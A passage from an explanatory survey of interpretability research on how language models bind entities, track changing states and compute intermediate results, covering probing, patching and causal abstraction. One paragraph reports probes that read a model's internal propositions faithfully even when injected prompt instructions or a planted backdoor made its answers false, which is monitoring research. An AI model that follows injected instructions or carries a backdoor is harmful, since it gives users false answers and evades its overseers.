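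According to the formula, exchanging the countries' IDs should change which country the model assigns to each person. The difference between the IDs, b_A(1) − b_A(0), can be found by averaging the second country's vectors over many texts and subtracting the average for the first, which cancels out the particular countries. Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand, which should exchange their IDs. The model's accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the people's IDs had the same effect, and exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

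The IDs also carry over between tasks. With three pairs per text, IDs from a task that listed all the people before all the countries gave 87% accuracy on the target task, compared with 88% for the target task's own IDs. IDs from questions about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 33% by chance. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, although in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

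Binding IDs are promising for structures that grow, because a new entity needs a new ID but not a new kind of role. Weighted sums of existing IDs often work as IDs too. But accuracy dropped to about 50% when two IDs were close together, so the model can probably distinguish only a limited number of entities.

### From tokens to a list of propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to build a readout whose length isn't fixed. For "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." it should produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). The method has three steps:

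- **Detect.** Four small linear probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, run on every token. Each probe has one direction per possible value. It outputs the value whose direction has the largest dot product with the token's vector, or "none" if every dot product is below a threshold.
- **Match.** For each country, occupation or food, a program compares the token's vector with the vector of every detected name. It makes the comparison in a binding subspace, a small set of directions in which the vectors of bound tokens are similar, and picks the most similar name.
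- **Assemble.** The program writes one proposition for each match. The type of attribute determines the relation, so a country always gives LivesIn.

A longer text produces more matches and so a longer list, with no new training. The researchers found the binding subspace with an algorithm based on second derivatives and confirmed by intervention that the model uses it for binding.

The probes for Tulu-2-13b, a chat version of Llama 2, were trained on simple template sentences and tested on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. The score was the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the probe's list and the true list, divided by the number in either. If the true list has six propositions and the probe finds five of them and adds a wrong one, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. The probes scored within 10% of what asking the model directly achieved.

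Feng and colleagues also tested cases in which the model's answers were wrong. They used prompts with injected instructions that led the model to answer falsely, a backdoor (a trigger planted during training), and questions on which the model's answers showed gender bias. In all three settings, the decoded propositions were more faithful to the text than the answers were. In a left-to-right model, misleading text that comes after the description can't change the vectors that the probes read. The result is more informative when the misleading text comes first, or when training has altered the model itself.

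Every test text described two people with three attributes each, so the experiments didn't test long lists. They also didn't include changes, which the researchers leave to future work. If someone trained the same probes on boxes and objects and ran them on the four-line story, the program would match every mention of the watch to a box. It would probably report the watch in both Box 0 and Box 1 even after line 4 had removed it, because the program can add entries to its list but has no rule for removing them.

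### Several entities at one token

The propositional probe assumes that each token holds information about one entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a token can hold information about several. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or courage. They recorded the layer 45 vector at each full stop in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers.

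Their multi-slot probe allows for the possibility that a model encodes "Alice is tall" one way while it is reading about Alice and another way once it has moved on to Bob. It has K linear classifiers, called slots, which all the characters share, and a separate router for each character. At token t, with activation vector h_t, the probe predicts character e's trait like this:

α_{e,t} = softmax(R_eᵀ h_t)

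z_{k,t} = W_kᵀ h_t

p_{e,t} = softmax(Σ_k α_{e,t,k} z_{k,t})

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the router R_e gives each slot a weight. Each slot's matrix W_k gives every trait a score, and the prediction p_{e,t} comes from the weighted total of these scores. The slots have no preassigned meanings. Training adjusts the slots and routers together, using every character described up to that point.

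With four slots, one specialised in the character being described and another in the character before it. The probe was almost perfect on the current character and did well on the previous one. Its accuracy dropped sharply for earlier characters, except for the first in the list, whose trait could still be read much later.

| Number of slots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
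| Average accuracy, Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

These averages cover 144 predictions per prompt, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that got the current character right and guessed the rest would score about 27%. Getting both characters right would raise the score to about 46%. The first two slots therefore account for most of what the probe can decode.

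The two slots' weights are nearly uncorrelated (0.11), so a probe trained to read Alice's trait at her own tokens would mostly miss it at Bob's. Wattenberg and Viégas had left open whether real networks encode the same content in different directions depending on its role, and the low correlation is evidence that they do. The roles are also relative, so when Carol's description begins, Bob becomes the previous character. The model then writes his trait into the previous-character slot at Carol's tokens, without having to change what it stored at Bob's.

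### What each slot is for

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the copies, with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The model seems to use them when asked who came after Alice. The researchers took a second list in which Alice and Carol had traded places, and transferred only its vectors for the sentences about Bob and David, who follow them, to the first list. These sentences had the same words in both lists, but the answer shifted from Bob towards David.

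The model also uses the previous-character slot to compare neighbours. When asked whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits, it became more likely to answer yes if the researchers changed the record of Alice's trait at Bob's token to the opposite of Bob's trait. Changing the record at the input to the MLPs had this effect, but changing only what later tokens could retrieve by attention did not.

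For direct questions, the model appears to use only the current-character slot. It answers questions about Alice's height from her own tokens, even though a probe can read her height at Bob's tokens. When the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, patching Alice's sentence changed its answer, but patching Bob's sentence had virtually no effect. The same was true when the model had to name the tall character.

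This predicts that models will struggle with sentences that force two pairings onto one word. One example is "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" belongs with both Alice preparing and Bob consuming. Bogdan and Lindsey asked models to complete sentences such as "Alice is the one who prepares". A model that recorded one pairing per object and guessed the other would score 75%. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each pairing had its own sentence. Two recent commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also did well when two pairings shared a word. They may store both pairings at "food", or they may store one of them at the full stop that follows. The behavioural test can't distinguish these possibilities, and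 researchers outside the companies can't probe these models.

The multi-slot probe's routers are its weak point for structures that change size. Each character has its own router, so a probe with eight routers can't read a ninth character, even though the slots would still apply. A handwritten routing rule could avoid this problem for the two most recent characters. The characters in these experiments also keep their traits and never leave the story.

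### Probing for an updated state

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested the two accounts of the boxes task directly. They trained three sets of linear probes at the word "the" in "Box 1 contains the", with one probe in each set for each of 100 possible objects:

- Global probes predict which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does.
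- Local probes predict whether the object is in the box that the question asks about.
- Mention probes predict whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

If a model stores the state, all three kinds of probe should be accurate. In CodeLlama-13B, an open model trained on program code, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy on mentioned objects (chance was about 12%), while the local probes reached almost 90% (chance was about 50%). The mention probes were also highly accurate. The model therefore has information about which objects are in the story, but a linear probe can't recover where most of them are. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

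The 90% figure overstates the probes' performance, because most mentioned objects aren't in the box in question. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their positive predictions were correct. They still did far better than probes at the box number in each operation. If the model were updating each box's contents as it read, those probes should have found what the box contained up to that point. In CodeLlama, they found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of their positive predictions were correct.

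Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from the whole text in parallel at the last token, rather than replaying the changes in order after the question, from lower layers to higher ones. For Box 1 in our story, replaying the changes would mean passing through "jar", "jar and watch" and "jar" again. When they trained probes for the box's earlier states, they found no tendency for these to appear in earlier layers. Small models trained on pure permutation tasks do combine changes layer by layer, so transformers can learn to work in sequence.

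The models were not very good at the task. In the setting used for the probes, CodeLlama gave exactly the right contents at most 23% of the time, however many times the box had been changed, and Llama at most 56%. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy rose to 91% for boxes changed once and 57% for those changed seven times. The probes found no global state in models that often failed, but a model that usually succeeds might have one, so it would be worth repeating the probes with the better prompt.

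### Removal by suppression

Tang and colleagues found that "Remove the watch from Box 1" attaches a tag to the word "watch" in that line rather than deleting anything. The tag makes the model less likely to produce "watch" later. They trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. The probes detected removal at both the object's token and the box number. When the researchers erased this information at the object's token, the model included the removed object in its answer again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, although the probes were more accurate there.

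So the tag that matters is attached to the object, not to its place in a box. Such a tag is enough for the standard task, in which every object is unique and nobody removes an object from the wrong box. Tang and colleagues predicted it would fail in three other situations and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| What the text says | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
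| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag fixed 66% of CodeLlama's failures with the hat and 73% of those with the pill, but only 24% of those with the peach, where the model also has to determine which operation came later. The 1% for Llama suggests that the larger model can do this, so suppression can't be its only mechanism.

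These failures are good evidence for the account because Tang and colleagues predicted them from the model's internals before testing its behaviour. They also answer part of the question about deletion. A probe for "watch" will still find the watch after line 4, and the model uses a separate mark to represent that the watch is gone when it answers.

### Redirecting the question

"Swap the contents of two boxes" is a harder instruction for a model that works this way, because it doesn't name any objects to tag. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used three boxes, R, S and T, containing a rabbit, a sock and a toy. After a swap of R and S, a model that updates its state would now pair R with the sock. Alternatively, it could leave the original pairs alone and redirect the question. If the boxes have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, the redirection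 is

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

A question about R starts with ID 0, which ρ changes to 1, and the model then retrieves the object with ID 1, the sock.

Patching experiments on four Gemma and Llama models favoured redirection. Information about the sock went straight from its original mention to the answer, whereas information about the boxes passed through the words of the swap instruction. Patching the full stop at the end of that instruction affected the answer only for the box in the original question. It should have changed the answers for all the boxes if the model had built an updated state by then. Patching the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect, which was consistent across all the boxes.

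Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, each of which reads from its own selection of earlier tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. A head selects tokens by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one, and for one group of heads this comparison seemed to match binding IDs. Shifting the query from one ID to another switched the ID that got the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. When the researchers also shifted the keys, so that they matched the query again, the figure fell to 12%. The pattern was weaker in the larger Gemma model, and in the Llama models attention depended mostly on the keys.

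This resembles the "lookback" mechanism that Prakash and colleagues described in 2025, in which a later token carries a pointer that matches an address at an earlier token, and the model fetches what is stored there. The swap changes which address the model looks up but doesn't change the stored contents.

Oh and Demberg say that their findings agree with those of Tang and colleagues, and on the main point they do, since neither group found a complete updated state before the question. The details differ because removing an object only requires the model to mark its name, while a swap requires it to carry information about the boxes through several steps. Tang and colleagues suspect that models don't update a state because the boxes task names every object it moves, so the model can look the names up. Oh and Demberg's models redirected the question even though the swap named only boxes, which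 is some evidence against this explanation. But the objects did appear earlier in the text, so the explanation could still be partly right.

The experiment used only three boxes, so it may make binding IDs look more dependable than they are. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that retrieval by order works well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but becomes imprecise in the middle. Models make up for this with a lexical mechanism, which uses the word the answer is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer. A probe that reads only order IDs would therefore lose track of entities in the middle of a long list, even when the model can still retrieve them.

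### When a failed probe is right

These studies suggest that the model may never build a representation of the boxes' updated contents. If so, a probe's failure to find one is the correct result, and trying another layer or token won't change it. A more powerful probe may succeed, but only by computing the updated contents itself.

The failure alone can't establish this, because the state might be nonlinear or spread over many tokens. Tang and colleagues' case is stronger because the same kind of probe, at the same token, could decode the contents of the box in question. Oh and Demberg's patching adds evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. But both studies used short, artificial texts with explicit instructions. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models on natural narratives, where the reader has to infer the changes,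 and found much better tracking than the boxes task had suggested, even in models with under a billion parameters. The study measured behaviour, so it is still unclear whether these models keep an updated state while they read a natural story.

If they don't, one way to get the whole state is to run the model once for each box, adding a question about that box to the end of the text and probing the model after the question. Each probe would show what the model can work out about that box when asked, which may be more than it had worked out while reading the story.

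## Finding sub-programs and intermediate results

In the boxes task, the models probably answered without working out the contents of every box. Any computation with several steps raises the same problem, because the network's algorithm determines which intermediate results exist. To find a sub-program, a researcher has to know which algorithm the network runs, or at least test several candidates.

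### Two ways to combine four rearrangements

Take three objects in a row, A, B and C, and four instructions:

1. Swap the first and second objects.
2. Swap the second and third objects.
3. Swap the first and second objects.
4. Move the last object to the front.

Following the instructions one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally ACB. The other method combines the instructions in pairs before applying them. Instructions 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and instructions 3 and 4 together swap the first and last objects. Combining those two results gives a single swap of the second and third objects, which also turns ABC into ACB.

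| Instructions combined | Step by step | In pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | BCA | Move the first to the end |
| 1 to 3 | CBA | Not needed |
| 3 and 4 | Not needed | Swap the first and last |
| 1 to 4 | ACB | Swap the second and third |

A network that works in pairs can reach the answer without computing CBA, and a network that works step by step never computes "swap the first and last". If each layer can combine two neighbouring results, a sequence of 100 instructions takes 99 layers step by step but only 7 in pairs.

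### Which method transformers learn

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on sequences of 100 such instructions, with three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every instruction. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open model. The five-object version is especially useful because many other problems, such as evaluating true-or-false formulas, can be translated into it.

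They compared four possible algorithms, including the two above. The third, which works only for the three-object version, counts certain kinds of rearrangement and needs the same small number of layers however long the sequence is. The fourth first computes parity, or whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. In the example, moving the last object to the front is equivalent to two swaps, so the total is five. An odd total leaves only BAC, CBA and ACB as possible answers, and the network then finds the right one by combining the remaining information in pairs.

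One way to tell these algorithms apart is to train a linear probe at each layer to predict the arrangement after each instruction. If the network uses the step-by-step method, each extra layer should make one more arrangement in the sequence readable. If it works in pairs, each extra layer should double the number of readable arrangements.

The other test uses patching. Li and colleagues changed the first instruction, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original vectors at one layer for every token up to some position, and checked whether the original answer came back. Under the step-by-step method, the effect of the first instruction moves one token per layer, so to bring back the original answer, the restored stretch must reach the second token after one layer, the third after two and the fourth after three. Under the pairwise method, it must reach the second, fourth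 and eighth tokens after those same layers.

Both tests showed the doubling pattern. Some models matched the pairwise method and others matched the version that starts with parity, and the two tests agreed for every model. In the parity models, a probe could read parity from an early layer onwards, and some early attention heads attended almost exclusively to instructions with odd parity. In the other models, a linear probe could read parity only at the last layer or not at all.

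No model matched the step-by-step method, which makes sense because a network with 12 layers can't take 99 steps one layer at a time. More surprisingly, none of the models trained on three objects learned the counting method, which would have been enough.

Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a model learned. Two copies of the same network, trained on the same problems, can therefore compute different intermediate results, and a parity probe that works on one may fail on the other. The method also affects performance, as the purely pairwise models generally did better on longer sequences.

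Li and colleagues point out that a network could pass these tests without running exactly the algorithm in question. Their probes looked for complete arrangements and for parity, not for partial products such as "swap the first and last", so the evidence for partial products comes from patching and from the attention patterns, which form something like several overlapping trees. Training a probe on the partial products would test for them more directly.

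The intermediate results to look for also depend on the architecture. State-space models carry a state from token to token, much as recurrent networks do. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) modified them so that the current input determines how the state changes, and the modified model learned to combine permutations with a single layer, as a recurrent network can. In such a model, the natural intermediate results to look for are the successive arrangements, including CBA.

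Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by the kinds of update they involve, with tasks that only set variables to given values below those in which variables affect each other, as in a swap. A model might combine rearrangements in pairs but handle "Put the watch into Box 0" by looking up the watch when asked about it.

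### When the first sum is missing

Given an expression such as 12 + 30 + 45, a model could compute 42 at the token for 30, where it has seen both numbers, and add 45 later. Mamidanna and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B needs that intermediate result.

The researchers replaced each token's vector after the first 15 layers with an average over many problems that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. In a sum containing 12 and 30, the vector at 30 could then contain information about 30 and about being in a sum, but not about the 12. In the next two layers, only the last token could collect information from the others, and in later layers it no longer could. All tokens could still attend to the marker at the start of the text, which the model needs. With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the problems it had solved without them. Separate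 attention heads in those two layers copied the first, second and third numbers to the last token.

The model therefore doesn't need to compute 42 at the second number. The unrestricted model might still compute it there without using it, and a linear probe couldn't show whether it does, since the probe can do the addition itself. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the model computes 42 at the last token. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues both found intermediate results in late layers when an expression mixed addition with multiplication. But with three numbers to add, the model could combine them all at once without computing 42 anywhere.

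The result also depends on how the problem is written. On word problems about cookies and on short Python programs, the same restricted network reproduced at most 2% of the full model's correct answers, even when the problems had only two numbers. For those inputs, apparently either more of the computation has to happen at the earlier tokens, or the last token has to receive information at other layers.

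### A search that runs backwards

Intermediate results were easier to find in a small transformer trained to find paths through trees (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*). The model receives the links of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and must write the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, and it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

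Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 9 → 12. The model must write 4 first, but it searches backwards from 12. The first layer stores each link at the token for its lower node, so the token for 12 also records that 9 is above it. A linear probe could read the complete link from that token with an F1 score of 1.00 after this layer, compared with 0.11 before it. (F1 combines the share of true items found with the share of reported items that are true.) At the last token, the second layer looks up the node above 12 and gets 9, and the third looks up the node above 9 and gets 4. With six layers, the model can climb five links this way.

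If the goal is further away, the model also climbs from other nodes. It does this at tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. One register might hold A → E → B while the last token holds B → C → goal, and the model can join the two at B. The number and lengths of these partial paths vary from tree to tree.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to read a partial path as a table with a yes or no for every possible link. The table can describe a path of any length, but only in trees with at most 16 nodes. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.93. They could label the training examples only after working out from the attention patterns which path each register should contain, so the probe confirmed an algorithm they had already largely identified.

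They also replaced the registers' vectors with vectors from other trees. This made no difference when the goal was up to four links away and very little at five, but it had a clear effect on longer paths, as the account predicts.

In the top layer, a probe for the nodes directly below the current one scored 0.98. The model does represent this information, but uses it for a fallback rule. When it can't find the whole path, it favours nodes that don't lead straight to a dead end. A researcher who assumed that the model searches forward from the root could easily have mistaken the probe's result for evidence of the first step of that search.

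### One probe for a graph of any size

The probes in the tree experiment had a fixed list of nodes. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, found a way to probe without one. They trained small models based on GPT-2 on computer-generated word problems whose quantities depend on one another. For example, a model might be given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and have to find Y. It has to write a solution that computes X and then Y, and skips E because Y doesn't depend on it.

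Because every problem has different quantities with different names, Ye and colleagues put the quantity's name in the model's input rather than training a separate probe for each quantity. They cut the text off at the point they wanted to study and added the name between two marker tokens. A linear classifier then read the final layer's vector at the closing marker. They also trained a small adjustment to the model's input vectors to help it handle the unfamiliar format, and froze the rest of the model.

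The same method answers six kinds of question. Here are examples for the moment after the model has written X = 5:

| What the probe predicts | Name added | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the final answer need it? | E | No |
| Does the first depend on the second? | E, X | Yes |
| Has the solution computed it yet? | X | Yes |
| What is its value? | X | 5 |
| Could the solution compute it next? | E | Yes |
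| Could the solution compute it next, and does the answer need it? | Y | Yes |

Running the dependency probe on every pair of names gives the whole graph. Running the other probes after each sentence of the solution shows how the state changes. A problem with twice as many quantities requires more runs but no new probes.

Ye and colleagues trained the model and the probes on problems that took up to 21 operations to solve. On problems that took 32, the dependency probe was correct for 99.2% of pairs with a dependency and 98.7% of pairs without one. This is strong evidence that the probe works with more operations than it was trained on. However, training and test problems had the same limit of 28 directly described quantities, so the longer problems mainly tested longer chains of calculation.

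They conclude that the model plans which quantities it needs before it writes the first step. They also conclude that it works out all the dependencies before it reads the question, although it doesn't need them all to solve the problems.

### Does the added name prompt the computation?

The added name's tokens pass through every layer of the network and can attend to the whole problem, so they can do more than select an answer that is already there. The model may work out whether E depends on X only because the probe's input mentions them. The adjustment to the input vectors could make this easier, and because it applies to the embedding layer, it can also change how the model represents the problem text.

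Ye and colleagues found that the same probe did much worse on a network with random weights. They also compared the probe with always giving the most common answer. For dependencies, that answer would be correct 83% of the time, so they reported accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases separately. These controls show that the probe relies on what the network has learned, but a trained network that works out dependencies on request would also pass them.

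The probe's mistakes are better evidence that it reads something the model uses. In one set of tests, with a newly chosen question for each problem, the model wrote 1,280 unnecessary quantities into otherwise correct solutions. The probe was correct for about 90% of quantities overall, but it labelled about 80% of the unnecessary ones as necessary, matching the model's errors instead of the true answer.

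Even so, this doesn't establish when the model made the error. It might have planned to include E from the beginning, or it might run the same faulty check on E both in the probe's input and when choosing the next step. The timing is also unclear in another result. Lower layers could identify necessary quantities close to the one in the question, and higher layers more distant ones. This looks like a backward search, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' model, but the search could happen before the name appears or at the name's own tokens.

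A researcher could find out by using restrictions like those of Mamidanna and colleagues to let the added name attend to the problem in only one late layer. One lookup might be enough to fetch a stored answer, but should not be enough to follow a long chain of dependencies. If the probe still succeeded on long chains, the model had probably worked out the dependencies beforehand. Such a test is particularly important for the claim that the model does this before reading the question, because the solutions never require the full graph.

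### Reading a program as it runs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a different control for a similar problem. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. Each training example contained five starting grids with their final grids, followed by a program that turned each starting grid into its final one. The examples never included the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

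As the model wrote each instruction, Jin and Rinard ran the program so far and trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle. The combined accuracy was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a probe with two hidden layers.

But the vectors might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe itself might have learned to run them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn left" means turn right and "turn right" means turn left. They ran the same programs with the new meanings, which gave new positions and directions, and trained new probes to predict these from the original vectors. If the vectors contained only the instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

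| Meaning of the instructions | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right exchanged | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| All five instructions reassigned | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

All the new probes did worse, so the vectors seem to fit the original meanings better. The comparison with all five instructions reassigned is imperfect, though, because that reassignment also gives the probe more changes to track. The two instructions for picking up and putting down markers originally don't affect anything the probe predicts, but after the reassignment they turn the robot.

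Exchanging left and right doesn't have this problem, and it has a smaller effect of 5.9 points for the linear probe and 1.7 for the most powerful one. These differences may understate what the model represents, because a probe can partly work out the mirrored path from the original one. But they mean that most of the 82.3% is not, by itself, evidence that the model tracks the robot.

Jin and Rinard also found some information about instructions the model hadn't written yet. Two steps ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that assumes nothing changes. One step ahead, the probe scored lower than the baseline (79.2% against 83.9%), although the baseline starts from the true current state, which the probe has to estimate.

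The programs had no loops, branches or functions, and there was always one robot, so the state had the same variables throughout and only their values changed at each step. In a program with functions, each call would create new variables that disappear when the call ends, and a fixed set of probes for position and direction would not cover them.

### Swapping variables between runs

Causal abstraction tests a whole proposed program. The researcher matches each variable in the program to some part of the network, such as a few directions in the activation vector at one layer. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs and copies the values of the part that stands for one variable from the second run into the first. If the network implements the program, its output should match what the program outputs when the same variable is changed in the same way.

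For (3 + 4) × 2, one candidate program adds first. Another multiplies first, computing 3 × 2 and 4 × 2 and adding the results. Both give 14. Suppose the second input is (1 + 5) × 3:

| | Add first | Multiply first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate values for (3 + 4) × 2 | 7 | 6 and 8 |
| Intermediate values for (1 + 5) × 3 | 6 | 3 and 15 |
| Value to swap | 6 replaces 7 | 3 replaces 6 |
| Predicted output | 6 × 2 = 12 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

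The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. This test is stricter than checking whether a swap has any effect, because the output has to change to a particular value.

Brinkmann and colleagues used a related test, causal scrubbing, which swaps values that should be equal. They proposed that the head in layer 3 writes the node two links above the goal. To test this, they took two different trees with the same node in that position and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. Performance stayed close to 100% of normal for paths of up to five links. A head that did nothing would also pass this test, so it works best together with swaps that should change the answer.

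A swap can also fail because the network has more than one way to compute the result. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) changed intermediate values that a model had written down or stored in extra, wordless tokens. Some later values changed as expected, but others stayed the same because the model had computed them through a shortcut that did not use the altered value. The proposed program then includes the right variable but leaves out one of the ways the model computes the result.

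### Programs without a fixed list of variables

In the example, both inputs have the same shape, so it is clear which value replaces which. Suppose the second input is instead ((1 + 5) × 3) − 4. If we match variables by their place in the tree, the left side of the top operation is 7 in the first expression and 18 in the second, so the swap should give 18 × 2 = 36. If we match them by order of evaluation, the first result is 7 in the first expression and 6 in the second, so the swap should give 6 × 2 = 12. The researcher therefore has to choose a rule for matching variables before running the test.

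The match between program and network must also become a rule, because a list made for three operations says nothing about where to find a fourth. The pairwise method for rearrangements has such a rule. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the vector at instruction t after ℓ layers holds the product of the latest 2^ℓ instructions:

h_{t,ℓ} = a_{t−2^ℓ+1} ⋯ a_t

Near the beginning of the sequence, the product starts from the first instruction. With this one formula, the researcher can work out which partial products exist and where they should be, for any sequence that the network has enough layers to handle. Twelve layers would in principle be enough for 4,096 instructions.

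Some variables will exist in only one of the two runs. For example, the subtraction of 4 has no counterpart in (3 + 4) × 2. A test that leaves out such cases never covers creation or deletion. A fuller test needs a variable that records whether an operation exists at a given place, and a prediction for what happens when its value changes. Copying the subtraction into the first run, for example, should turn 14 into 10. McCoy and colleagues made a similar change when they moved a letter between Python lists. As with their other edits to roles, the researcher may have to edit the vectors at several tokens.

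### Maps that can fit any program

Researchers often find the directions that stand for a variable by training a map from the activation vector to the program's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that if this map can take any form, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network, so a successful match is not evidence that the network runs the algorithm. With nonlinear maps, swaps succeeded more than 80% of the time even in networks with random weights.

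A sufficiently flexible map, like a powerful decoder, can recover (3 + 4) × 2 from the network's vector and compute the 7 itself. When the researcher replaces the 7 with a 6, the map can run in reverse and produce a vector that leads the network to output 12. Another map could do the same with 6 and 8, the products 3 × 2 and 4 × 2, so the same network would seem both to add first and to multiply first. Interventions therefore don't prevent this error if the map computes the intermediate results itself.

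One response is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a vector but can't evaluate arbitrary expressions. Most researchers working on causal abstraction already assume linearity, often without saying so. But a linear map will miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Requiring linearity also doesn't fully solve the problem, because a linear map can still add two numbers.

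Another option is to avoid training a map. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the entire output of an attention head, and Li and colleagues restored entire vectors, so neither had a map that could learn the task. But these tests are coarser, because they can't separate two variables that share a vector, as the 7 and the 2 may at the last token.

If a researcher trains a map, it should at least work on inputs unlike those used to fit it, and the same procedure should fail on a random network. For programs of varying size, a natural test is to fit the map on expressions with two or three operations and try it on expressions with five. A map that had only memorized the answers for small expressions would be unlikely to succeed on the larger ones. The network itself must still be able to solve the larger expressions, though. Li and colleagues' models became unreliable on inputs slightly longer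 than those they were trained on, so a failed swap at those lengths might only reflect the network's own failure.

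## Plans built and revised over repeated steps

In a 12-layer transformer, each token's vector goes through 12 layers of computation, whether the problem is easy or hard. Other networks apply the same few layers repeatedly, so the amount of computation can vary. Each pass overwrites the state from the previous pass, so a researcher can track how the state changes.

The clearest example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game. The network controls a player who must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

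### A state shaped like the board

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers and makes three passes through them, called "ticks", before every move. Each layer's state has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the same small set of weights updates every square from its own numbers and those of its neighbours. The network learns by trial and error, without being given a planning algorithm or a model of the game.

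Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a DRC that solved 97.3% of new levels. Their main probe predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off a given square. The five possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The same linear probe is used for every square, and its only input is g_{x,y}, the list of 32 numbers for the square at (x, y). It has one list of weights, w_k, for each answer k, making 160 weights in total. The correct answers come from what the player did in the rest of the game. A second probe predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto the square.

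Suppose that a box in the top left corner has to go two squares down and two to the right. The correct answers are then:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | Down (box) | Never | Never |
| Row 2 | Down | Never | Never |
| Row 3 | Right | Right | Never (target) |

A route of twenty squares would have twenty directions instead of four, but the probe would need no new weights. After the first push, the answer for the top left square changes to "never", so the probe's target also reflects the removal of finished steps.

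Bush and colleagues compared these probes with probes that read the board instead of the network's state. They also tried probes that read a 3 × 3 patch of squares. The table gives F1 scores for the four directions, using the network's second layer for boxes and its third for the player.

| Probe reads | Box, one square | Box, 3 × 3 patch | Player, one square | Player, 3 × 3 patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
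| Network's state | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Board | 0.00–0.31 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.23 or less | 0.33–0.35 |

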